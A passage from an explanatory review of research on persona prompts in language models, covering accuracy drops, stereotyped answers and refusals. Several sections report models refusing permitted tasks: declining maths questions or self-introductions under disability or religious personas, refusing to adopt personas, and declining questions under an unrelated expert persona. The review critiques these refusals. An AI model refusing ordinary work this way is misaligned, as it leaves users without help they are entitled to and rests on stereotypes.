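Two features of the design probably widen the gap. First, the direct question allowed "unknown" as an answer, while the personas had to choose one of two actions. Second, the models wrote the personas themselves, after a prompt that asked how likely this person would be to evacuate. A group stereotype could enter the description at that point, and the later decision would follow it. An instruction such as "a religious person" gives the model no such description, so the results don't carry over directly to the personas that Gupta and colleagues used.

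The same method still finds group differences in much newer models. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 506 everyday decisions in which the choices of personas played by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 differed by group. In one case, only 25% of the very conservative personas completed the census online, while every persona in the other political groups did. In almost half of the cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice. When the researchers reran 306 of the cases on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order in more than 92% of them.

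These cases show that a persona can shift a recent model's choices in ways that no single response would reveal. Filling in the census on paper, for example, is sensible and looks odd only when responses are compared across groups. The cases don't show how common such splits are, because the procedure searched for them, discarding scenarios with no clear difference and regenerating them up to three more times. They also can't show a loss of reasoning ability, because they have no correct answers.

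Human reviewers may not notice even then. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which of the cases most deserved a review for bias, and some participants dismissed a split because it matched what they already believed. One participant found it understandable that non-binary people would rather pay at the petrol pump than go inside. If a persona-conditioned judge makes errors that fit a familiar stereotype, a reviewer who shares the stereotype might mistake them for good role-play.

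Some other evidence cited for this gap concerns a different contrast. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, with and without alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Alignment cut the model's agreement with openly racist associations from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model only had to pair the words "black" and "white" with good or bad terms, the share of pairings biased against "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) likewise found that eight open-weight models relied more on stereotypes when a prompt hinted at a person's group than when it named the group.

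Both studies vary how clearly the prompt refers to the group. A persona instruction names the group outright, so if clear reference were all that mattered, personas should produce fairly little bias. Sun and colleagues found that bias fell to 38.5% when they replaced the colour words with names that suggest a race. GPT-3.5's behaviour therefore needs another explanation. One difference is that a question about disabled people's ability is recognisably about prejudice, while a calculus problem is not, whatever persona the model is given.

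### Refusals to take on the persona

In the disabled persona's refusals, the model accepted the identity and then cited it as a reason not to answer. Models can also refuse to adopt a persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested 162 personas on seven models and distinguished refusals to do the task, refusals to adopt the persona ("I cannot be a gay person, as I am an artificial intelligence"), and blanket refusals that give no reason.

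That reason would apply equally to every human persona, yet the rates differed widely. Across the seven models, the average refusal rate was 9.0% for "black person" and 4.3% for "white person", the next highest among the racial personas. Google's Gemma-7B refused 28.7% of prompts as a "black person" but 3.0% as an "african-american person". Such different rates for near-synonyms suggest that particular words trigger the refusal, rather than any judgment about whether the role is appropriate.

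Both kinds of refusal occurred in *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024), which tested models on questions about social customs. One response began "As a transgender man, I don't have personal opinions or knowledge". For Black, White and dark-skinned personas, models often declined on the grounds that the request "relies on harmful stereotypes about race and cultural understanding". The first response attributes ignorance to the persona, while the second rejects the request to avoid that kind of stereotyping. A count of refusals would treat them alike.

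The largest study of such refusals is *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). It tested 15 personas on 16 small and medium-sized open-weight models, using three tasks: a logical task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and rating offensiveness. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the logical questions, 5.6% of the politeness ratings and 14.7% of the offensiveness ratings. Almost all the refusals on the logical task came from two Llama-2 models, and the newer models refused almost none of its questions.

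The Black, White, transgender and Muslim personas refused most often, and the able-bodied persona refused least. Any mention of race next to offensive text seems to have been enough to trigger a refusal, since the White persona's high rate is hard to explain by a stereotype that White people are incompetent. These refusals therefore look more like a result of safety training than like the excuses GPT-3.5 gave for its disabled and religious personas.

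Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work has overestimated the effects of personas, and their results for some models support this. Llama-2-13B refused 87% of the offensiveness ratings with a persona, but it also refused about 75% without one. Gemma-2-9B, however, refused 13.2% with a persona and almost none without. The conclusion also covers only refusals, since the study did not measure whether the answers were right. Even the count of refusals may miss the kind of abstention that Gupta and colleagues found. It included only responses that began with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so it would have left out one that began "As a religious person, my beliefs".

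Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate depended heavily on the answer format. When the prompt allowed an explanation, the model refused about 40% of the offensiveness ratings. Its average over three equally common formats was 13.2%, so it must have refused almost nothing when the prompt required a bare label. Strict formats are common in automated judging, where a program has to read the verdict. They may turn refusals into answers without making those answers any better, which would lower r in the formula but leave any damage in a.

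Low refusal rates in later work are therefore only partly reassuring. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), no model refused more than about 4% of its rating tasks. But in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), a study of abortion stigma, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4, fill in a questionnaire as 627 different women. Four of the five gave Black personas significantly higher scores than White personas for worry about other people's judgment, the opposite of the pattern among real patients who had completed the same questionnaire. The models answered and stayed in role, but most still inferred personal experience from race.

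Disability, the attribute behind the most striking refusals of 2023, also prompted refusals in *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study asked eight models to introduce themselves as people with 26 specified attributes. One, a role-play model called HER-32B, sometimes refused when the persona had an intellectual disability, citing policies against "dehumanizing or stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups". The paper gives no rate for these refusals and reports them only for this model.

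This refusal is better than GPT-3.5's response in one respect, since it contains no false statement about what disabled people can do and wouldn't lower a reader's opinion of them. But the request was only for a self-introduction, and people with intellectual disabilities introduce themselves all the time. Declining on these grounds treats any portrayal of such a person as demeaning, which is a rather bleak assumption about them.

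Another refusal by HER-32B suggests that its stereotypes remain. It declined to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, partly because such a temperament might not suit "a stable accounting career". Xiao and colleagues read this as a stereotype about who becomes an accountant. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because the lack of education is a fairer objection, but the remark about temperament supports their reading.

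The best way to test whether the stereotype is gone would be to give HER-32B questions with known answers and compare its accuracy when it accepts the disabled persona with its no-persona baseline. Intellectual disability is a harder case than physical disability, because a lower score on some questions might be a fair portrayal of some people. Xiao and colleagues did not test reasoning, so we can't tell from the refusals they recorded whether the association has weakened or the model just declines before the association can affect its answers.

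Published results can also leave out refusals of this kind. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a study of how the wording of persona prompts affects stereotyping, excluded responses in which the model dropped its persona and answered as an AI assistant. This is sensible for analysing how models portray people, but if models drop some personas more often than others, the remaining responses overrepresent the personas and wordings that led to fewer refusals.

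If a judge refuses the persona, r is 1, A is 0 and a is undefined. If a developer removed the persona instruction and tried again, the model would probably answer with its usual accuracy, but the panel would then have one more default judge and none representing people with intellectual disabilities.

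## Why a persona changes a model's reasoning

When GPT-3.5 declined a mathematics question "as a physically-disabled person", its response included a reason, but that reason may not be what caused it to decline. Gupta and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know where the abstentions came from. The model could have learned them from its original training text or from later training on human feedback, or OpenAI could have added a filter that produced them. The wrong answers are even harder to explain because they come with no stated reason.

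There are four main explanations, and more than one of them can be true of the same model.

The simplest explanation is imitation. The prompt asks the model to answer as a certain person would, the model treats that person as bad at the task, and it answers at that level. If so, accuracy should fall most when the instruction mentions abilities, and it should recover when the prompt adds that the person is as able as anyone else. A model told that it is bad at mathematics should also do at least as badly as one told only that it is disabled.

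Models may also absorb stereotypes from their training text. Naming a group would then make answers associated with that group more likely, even if the prompt didn't ask the model to imitate anyone. Accuracy should fall most in subjects where people hold prejudices about the group, even with mildly worded prompts. Models trained on similar text should show similar patterns.

Safety training would have a different effect. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model may overapply this training by declining any prompt that pairs a sensitive identity with a sensitive subject. If so, we would expect refusals rather than wrong answers. The refusals would cluster on sensitive subjects, and their rate would change abruptly when a developer changed its training.

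Finally, the loss in reasoning performance may be noise, since any extra words in a prompt shift a model's output a little. If so, two synonyms for one persona should differ in their effect about as much as two unrelated personas, gains should be about as common as losses, and the ranking of personas should not carry over from one model to another.

Imitation and stereotypes are difficult to separate, because a model can't imitate a person's abilities without assuming what they are. That assumption would come from the stereotype, and the instruction to adopt the persona would prompt the model to act on it.

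### Was the model only following instructions?

The strongest objection to calling these results bias is that the researchers asked for them. In one of the three persona instructions, they told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", and a model playing a small child plays the part badly if it answers like a professor.

Models can lower their performance to fit an assigned persona. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look. The correct answer is the cupboard, which most real children can give from about the age of four. Both models answered correctly more often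 as the stated age rose, and their language became more complex. Milička and colleagues argue that the abilities people attribute to a model actually belong to the character it is simulating at the time.

A child's age is information about their ability, unlike a person's religion or physical disability. No instruction included the claim that a disabled person can't do algebra, so the model must have added that limitation itself. Being asked to portray the persona faithfully doesn't justify adding it, because it makes the portrayal inaccurate.

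The baselines count against the explanation that groups differ in average schooling and the model was imitating an average member of each. Most people can't answer questions from both college chemistry and professional law, yet the "Human" persona scored about as well as no persona. The model's answers showed much less knowledge when the persona was a disabled person, so any imitation of ability was very selective.

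The "Human" baseline shows that the demanding wording isn't the only cause of the weaker reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the meaning of "religious" matters or whether mentioning any attribute would have the same effect. Testing that requires a persona with an irrelevant attribute, such as a favourite colour.

Only one of the three instructions mentions "knowledge and abilities", and large gaps remained under the other two, so that phrase can't be the whole cause. But the two milder wordings still demand faithfulness to the persona's "nature" or "characteristics", which a model could take to include ability, so the comparison doesn't rule out the instructions as the cause.

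Luz de Araujo and Roth used a milder instruction, "You are a" followed by the persona. With a later version of GPT-3.5, the best and worst of their 162 personas still differed in accuracy by almost 21 percentage points, averaged over three question sets. The atheist persona did best and the fascist persona did worst. This comparison is not entirely fair, because one of the sets, TruthfulQA, tests for popular misconceptions, and an accurate portrayal of a fascist may include false beliefs. With GPT-4, the gap was under 5 points. So personas can change accuracy even when the prompt doesn't demand a faithful portrayal, at least in the weaker model.

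### Telling a model that it is able, or that it is not

If the model is only imitating someone it assumes is less able, correcting that assumption should restore its accuracy. Gupta and colleagues tried two sentences that told the model to treat the persona's abilities as equal to any human's. Across four subjects, either sentence reduced the average gap between the able-bodied and physically disabled personas from 44% to about 25%. Across a different four subjects, the average gap between the atheist and religious personas rose from 53% to 54% with one sentence and to 59% with the other.

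The subject sets are small, so this is only a hint, but it fits the model's excuses. With the disabled persona, most of them were claims of being unable to answer, which a statement about ability directly contradicts. Some of the excuses with the religious persona were objections on principle, and telling the model that it is competent does not address those.

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, ran the opposite test. They told models to play a middle-school student who is bad at mathematics, listed difficulties such as careless arithmetic and giving up quickly, and asked for realistic mistakes. The prompt ended with almost the same "adopt the identity" wording that Gupta and colleagues used. In a further condition, it also included the student's race. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 school word problems,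 averaged over three runs.

| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, African American | Weak student, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
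| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

GPT-3.5 lost less than 2 points when it was prompted to be a weak student, described at length as bad at mathematics. An earlier version lost more than a third of its accuracy when it was described only as physically disabled. The comparison is rough because the weak student was given easier questions and was supposed to make mistakes rather than decline to answer. Still, if deliberate imitation were the main cause, the explicit prompt about mathematics should have had the larger effect.

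The imitation explanation is a better fit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B, which both lost at least 25 points. Adding a race to the persona recovered roughly half of the lost points, and "White" helped about as much as "African American". So the extra description more likely weakened the instruction to do badly than triggered a racial stereotype.

In the same study, the reasoning model o1 wrote like a struggling student, sometimes making a mistake and then correcting it, but still got 99% right. A persona can therefore change how the reasoning reads without changing the answer. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether its response fitted the persona and revise it, its accuracy fell from 74% to 27%. Asking a judge to check that it has stayed in character might similarly reduce its accuracy if the model associates the character with poor reasoning.

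### Stereotypes, safety training and stray words

To test whether persona effects were just noise from wording, Luz de Araujo and Roth compared 162 personas with a control group made up of "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. If wording alone moved the scores, the paraphrases should have varied as much as the personas did. In all seven models they varied less, and their scores stayed close to the no-persona baseline. But all 30 control phrases describe a character close to the model's default, so the control only shows how much rewording matters for that character. An unusual phrase with no social meaning might move the scores more.

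Some rankings of personas also recurred across models, which noise would not produce. On TruthfulQA, the atheist persona scored higher than every religious persona. On MMLU, the man and woman personas scored higher than the non-binary and transgender ones, and personas with more education scored higher than those with less. The seven models come from several companies, so the most likely common source is the text they were all trained on. The gaps that Gupta and colleagues found also matched familiar stereotypes in some subjects but not all.

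A persona can also cause errors unrelated to its supposed ability. Luz de Araujo and Roth used BBQ, a test in which some questions about two people don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". All 18 personas whose groups appear in the test ranked worse for accuracy on questions about their own group than they did overall. They were more likely to pick the member of their own group when they should have picked "unknown". These wrong answers often went against the usual prejudice, so the personas were less biased against their own group. A judge with a persona might make the same mistake in a debate that concerns its own group.

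Some of the loss may come from the persona instruction itself, whatever identity it names. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every version of an expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, and that the shortest version lowered it least. Experts are usually thought of as knowledgeable, so neither stereotypes nor imitation explains this drop. The paper suggests that a persona prompt makes the model focus on following instructions rather than recalling facts. That could slightly lower accuracy under every persona, but it would not explain why two personas of about the same length, such as an able-bodied and a physically disabled person, score so differently.

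Safety training explains many refusals but little else about how personas change a model's reasoning. In the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, models refused mostly on offensive text and rarely on logical questions, as this explanation predicts. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. Refusals almost disappeared in later Llama models but became more common in Google's Gemma 2, which suggests that they depend on each developer's training choices. The prompts also asked how "a Black person", for example, would label a text. This asks the model to generalise about a group, which a cautious model has more reason to refuse than playing a role.

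Caution doesn't fully explain the pattern. *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* reports that models refused more often for personas that people see as less socially desirable. The political personas in Gupta and colleagues' study rarely abstained, so safety training can't account for their wrong answers. It also fits poorly with the disabled persona's excuses, since a model trained to avoid demeaning people should not say that disabled people can't do mathematics. Later training may teach a model to admit its limits, and the model may then draw on a stereotype for a limit to admit, but nobody has tested this combined explanation.

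### Following one word through a model

All of this evidence comes from comparing prompts with answers. To study the cause, Poonia and Jain (2025) looked at what happens inside the model. Their paper, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, covers three small open-weight models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which moves information between words, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the numbers at each word separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The numbers each part produces are called its activations. Activation patching copies some activations from one run of the model into another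 to find out which parts cause a difference in the answer.

The method has five steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one word, such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student", and follow each with the same multiple-choice question. The prompt ends just before the answer letter, so the next word is the answer.
2. Keep only the questions that the model gets right with the first persona and wrong with the second.
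3. Run the first prompt and save the activations. This is the clean run.
4. Run the second prompt, which gives the wrong answer. This is the corrupted run.
5. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the output of one part with its saved output from the clean run. If the right answer gains ground, that part carries some of the persona's effect.

To measure the gain, Poonia and Jain use the relative logit difference,

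Δᵣ = [l(P) − l(C)] − [m(P) − m(C)],

where l is the logit of the correct answer, m is the mean logit of the four options, P is the patched run and C is the corrupted run. Suppose B is correct, and the corrupted run gives A, B, C and D the logits 4.0, 3.6, 2.0 and 2.0, with a mean of 2.9. If patching changes them to 3.8, 4.2, 2.0 and 2.0, the mean becomes 3.0 and Δᵣ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If patching leaves B alone and only lowers A to 3.2, the mean falls to 2.7 and Δᵣ is 0.2. B then wins, although its own logit hasn't moved. A measure that tracked only the correct answer would miss this.

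Across ten pairs of personas, the MLPs in the first few layers and the attention in the middle layers had the largest effects. Patching only the position of the identity word in the first MLP worked nearly as well as patching every position. The early MLPs had almost no direct effect on the output, so they must act through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation of the persona, which the middle attention layers use to shape the answer.

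The researchers also supported this by testing individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Several heads gave unusually high attention to racial words such as "Asian". When they replaced the early MLP output for "Asian" with the output for "good", that attention fell sharply.

The method finds where identity information travels, but it doesn't show that the persona makes the model worse. Step 2 keeps only the questions where the second persona did worse, so undoing the change was bound to look like an improvement. The counts before this selection show how much it leaves out. Each row gives the number of questions that only one persona in the pair got right, out of about 14,000.

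| Pair of personas | Only the first right | Only the second right |
|---|---|---|
| good student, bad student | 272 | 245 |
| good student, sharp student | 71 | 72 |
| dumb student, bad student | 237 | 255 |
| White student, Black student | 188 | 157 |
| African student, British student | 197 | 195 |
| helpful assistant, White student | 300 | 246 |

The "bad student" did better than the "good student" on 245 questions and worse on 272, a difference that chance could easily produce. "Good" and "sharp" behave like synonyms. "Dumb" and "bad" also mean much the same here, but swapping them changed the result on nearly as many questions as swapping "good" and "bad" did. Most of these changes cancel out, as the noise explanation predicts.

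Averaged over all questions, the probability given to the correct answer was only 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point, lower with the negative personas than with the positive ones. This difference is statistically solid because it rests on so many questions. Poonia and Jain found no clear pattern for race.

These models have between one and three billion parameters and answered with a single letter, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning first. They also showed no drop close to GPT-3.5's, so the mechanism Poonia and Jain traced may not be what causes a 35% drop. The mechanism is also consistent with several of the explanations, since a stereotype and an instruction to imitate could both act through the same layers.

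Two studies from 2026 look at personas as directions in a model's activations, meaning patterns of numbers that strengthen as a trait becomes more pronounced. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ties the default helpful-assistant character to one such direction and finds that prompts can push a model away from it. If some of a model's accuracy depends on that character, any persona far from it could reduce accuracy, though a model may change character without losing ability. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tracked several persona directions while four models reasoned. These measurements helped predict whether the answer would be correct. Adjusting the activations along these directions raised accuracy in three models and lowered it in the fourth, so the link to reasoning seems real but differs between models.

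### Carrying a result to another model or wording

If stereotypes in shared training text fully explained persona effects, a developer could measure the effects in one model and apply the results to the next. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well such results carry over. The study measured 57 attributes, from age and gender to risk tolerance and sleep quality, in seven pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model, trained only to continue text, and the same model after further training.

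The questions covered opinions, decisions and social judgments, and each offered two options, A and B. For each prompt, the researchers computed the log odds of A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The effect of an attribute is the change in log odds when only that attribute changes. If a risk-loving persona chooses A with probability 60% and a cautious one with 40%, the log odds are about 0.4 and −0.4, so the effect is about 0.8.

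The base models had such effects before any training to follow instructions or to refuse. This favours the stereotype explanation, at least for opinions. Further training mostly kept the direction of the effects but changed their size unevenly. In OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first stage of further training strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effects of gender shrank in all three question types. Training to be fair about gender might have caused this, but the study doesn't identify a mechanism.

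Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of changes could predict answers to new questions. The simplest prediction multiplies every effect in the base model by the same number. A more detailed one uses a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and question type. In OLMo-3, separate multipliers reduced the squared error by about 8% compared with the single multiplier. The improvement was statistically significant in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, but not in the other five pairs.

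Zhou and colleagues applied the gains from each pair to each of the other six, allowing one overall adjustment. In 40 of the 42 transfers, the gains from another model predicted worse than the single multiplier. Allowing a second adjustment removed the significant losses but brought almost no benefit.

Rewording the prompt caused similar trouble. In all six pairs tested, gains measured afresh on the new wording predicted better than gains carried over from the old one. The two sets of gains could correlate at 0.97 to 0.99, but mostly because they shared the same average. With the average removed, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. A developer who checked only the original correlations would wrongly conclude that the wordings were interchangeable. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt did less harm.

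An attribute's effect also depends on the rest of the description. When the researchers placed an attribute inside a full profile of a person, its effect in the base models shrank to between 2% and 10% of its size in isolation. A test of "a religious person" may therefore be a poor guide to how a judge behaves when its prompt contains a page of biography.

None of these questions has a correct answer, so the study measures changes in opinions and choices, not losses of accuracy. It applies to accuracy only by analogy, but Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023. The gap between their able-bodied and physically disabled personas was wide in GPT-3.5 and much narrower in Llama-2. Stereotypes in the training text may explain why a model has such associations, but they don't predict which ones will affect a particular model's answers under a particular prompt.

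## Whether newer models still lose accuracy

GPT-4-Turbo lost much less accuracy to personas than GPT-3.5 did. Later studies have mostly found small average effects, with large drops on some tasks. But most of these studies used other personas, and hardly any measured accuracy with the disability and religion personas that lowered it most in 2023.

### Jobs, relationships and ethnic groups

An early study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), assigned models jobs and relationships instead of social groups. Of its 162 roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". The revised version of the paper covers nine open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Combining every role with 2,410 MMLU questions and four prompt wordings gives more than 1.5 million answers per model.

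None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no measurable difference, and some lowered accuracy. More roles hurt the large Llama 3 model than the small one, but none significantly changed the accuracy of the small or large Qwen2.5 model.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to pick the best role for each question. Picking with hindsight raised accuracy significantly, but their methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than a random choice. They conclude that the effect of a role may be largely random. The gain from hindsight doesn't count against this. Suppose a model has only a 2% chance of answering some question correctly under any one role. If the roles are independent, the chance that at least one of the 162 gets it right is

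1 − 0.98¹⁶² ≈ 96%.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested socio-demographic personas: two sexes, four ethnic groups and three kinds of migrant (expatriate, migrant and refugee). Four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, answered 100 questions in each of 18 MMLU subjects and gave only the letter of the answer. The researchers compared every pair of personas within a group, which makes one pair for sex, six for ethnicity and three for migrants. The total number of comparisons was

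(1 + 6 + 3) × 4 models × 18 subjects = 720.

Five of the 720 differences were statistically significant, and two remained so after a correction for the number of pairs in each group. Sorokovikova and colleagues call the differences negligible and mostly random.

Five is oddly few, since a test at the 5% level should produce about 36 false alarms in 720 tries. This is probably because the test had little power. McNemar's test, which they used, considers only the questions that one persona gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are five such questions and the same persona gets them all right, the exact p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.063, which is not significant. With six, it is 0.031. So in the exact version of the test, no difference below six percentage points can be significant on 100 questions, and the gap must be larger if each persona gets some of these questions right. If a persona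 lowered accuracy by two points in every subject, the difference would almost never be significant.

The 720 tests also compare personas only with each other, so they can't detect a loss that all the personas share. The choice of groups made a null result likely, because even in the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the personas for men, women and four racial groups together had only seven significant drops out of a possible 144. The result is better evidence of progress since the November version of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, where gaps by race and gender were common.

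### What a persona should do to a score

A change in accuracy isn't always a fault, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues set out three requirements, which they call desiderata, each with its own metric. The first two metrics use Adv(p, T), the persona's gain or loss against the no-persona baseline.

- *Expertise advantage*: for an expert in the right field, Adv(p, T) should be zero or more.
- *Robustness*: the lowest advantage in a set I of irrelevant personas, Rob(I, T) = min Adv(p, T) over all p in I, should be zero.
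- *Fidelity*: a relevant attribute, such as education, should shift performance in the expected direction. The metric is Kendall's τ, which compares the expected ranking of personas with the observed one. It is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the number of pairs.

The six education levels, from "uneducated" to graduate, form 15 pairs. If 12 pairs are in the expected order and three are reversed, τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

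They applied these metrics to nine open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks totalling 21,575 questions. The expert personas mostly met their requirement, helping or making no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, though, very specialised experts did significantly worse than no persona on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they improved. These results are more favourable than those in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, where every version of an expert persona lowered MMLU accuracy.

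By the fidelity standard, a model should answer less accurately as a person with little schooling. On average, each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, so the five steps from uneducated to graduate would add about 3.5 points. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the education ranking most often. This is a problem for judges because education is a standard item in demographic profiles, and a designer who includes it to represent someone's outlook may also get a less accurate judge. The prompt doesn't specify whether the designer wanted education to affect the judge's outlook or its accuracy.

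Models failed the robustness requirement most clearly, with drops of almost 30 percentage points. However, the metric exaggerates the problem because it is based only on the worst persona in each set.

### The worst of twelve names

Any change to a prompt alters some answers, even if it doesn't affect the model's ability. Suppose a name changes the result on 40 of 500 questions, and each change is as likely to be from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The net change then has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 answers (1.3 percentage points). Over many such names, the average change approaches zero.

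The worst name in a set will still look harmful even if no name affects accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used 12 names, and the expected minimum of 12 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about −1.63, so by chance alone the worst name should score about 1.63 × 1.3 ≈ 2.1 points below the baseline. For their six colours, the expected minimum is −1.27 and the expected loss is about 1.6 points.

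Since noise alone makes the metric negative, the result depends on how the significance test treats it. The paper reports a binomial test with a threshold of 0.05 and describes no adjustment for having picked the worst persona. By the calculation used earlier for 24 datasets, the chance that at least one harmless persona in the set shows a significant drop is

1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 26% for the names, and 1 − 0.975⁶ ≈ 14% for the colours.

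Over 27 tasks, that would produce about seven false alarms for names and four for colours. The true numbers are probably somewhat lower, because the personas share one baseline and their results tend to rise and fall together. Dividing the threshold by the number of personas, which gives about 0.004 for names, would prevent most of these false alarms.

The share of tasks with a significant effect ranged from 14% to 59%. The lowest share, for colours in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, could be due to chance. The highest, 16 of 27 tasks, was found for names in Llama-3.1-8B and for colours in Llama-3.1-70B, and is too high to be explained by false positives.

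Random changes can't explain the drop of almost 30 points either. Even on the smallest task, with 200 questions, such a drop would mean nearly 60 fewer correct answers. That is about four standard deviations from zero, even if the name or colour had changed the result on every question. The drop may still have a mundane cause, such as the extraction script missing answers because the persona changed their phrasing.

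Luz de Araujo and colleagues also ran a regression that avoids the problem with the minimum by estimating the average effect of irrelevant personas, allowing for differences between models and tasks. The average effect was a significant drop in accuracy, so irrelevant details seem to lower accuracy, though by less than the worst cases suggest.

In another regression, model size had no significant effect on robustness. A sample of nine models is too small to rule out an effect, but the result gives no reason to expect that size alone will fix the problem. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was among the least robust models, although prompts designed to protect accuracy worked only in the largest ones.

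### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

The clearest recent accuracy losses come from low-knowledge personas. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google, including the reasoning model o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used expert personas, such as "a world-class expert in Physics", and three low-knowledge ones: a layperson, a young child and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

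The questions were hard enough for a drop in accuracy to show. They were the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, on which people with doctorates in the field score 65%, and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt at temperature 1, so the scores could reflect shifts in answer probabilities that temperature 0 can hide.

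No expert persona improved any model's accuracy on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained from all five expert personas, and by almost 9 percentage points with the engineering expert. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

Basil and colleagues describe the low-knowledge personas as consistently harmful, and more harmful the more ignorance they imply, but their GPQA results are less consistent. All three personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona lowered GPT-4o's, but the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 9.8 points (95% interval 2.9 to 16.4). With dozens of comparisons, this single gain may well be due to chance.

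A model that meets the fidelity requirement should lose accuracy here, since a toddler shouldn't be able to answer doctoral physics questions. The losses still matter for judges, because they show that a reasoning model from 2025 can do worse when it plays someone less capable. The o1 model had kept its 99% accuracy on school mathematics while playing a weak student, perhaps because the problems were too easy for the role to make a difference.

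Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced refusals much like those of 2023. When Basil and colleagues gave it an expert persona from an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question (42%), usually citing a lack of expertise. The persona described deep knowledge of one field but did not mention ignorance of any other, so the model added that limit itself. GPT-3.5 did the same when its responses under a religious persona disclaimed any knowledge of physics. A judge with a lawyer or nurse persona could fail in the same way when a debate turns to a technical point.

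### Perfect scores and a reversed gap

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) tested the strongest models in any of these accuracy studies. It gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The 15 personas were students from low, middle or high socio-economic backgrounds, with profiles covering their parents' income, education and jobs, and their own preparation for the test. Suresh left out race and other protected identities to avoid reproducing stereotypes.

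GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly under every persona. This rules out a collapse like GPT-3.5's, but not a modest loss. Only 28 different questions remained after exclusions, and a model with a true error rate of up to about 10% could plausibly answer all of them correctly. The questions also came from tests given in 2007, so some may have been in the models' training data. A persona could also weaken a model's reasoning without causing errors on questions this easy.

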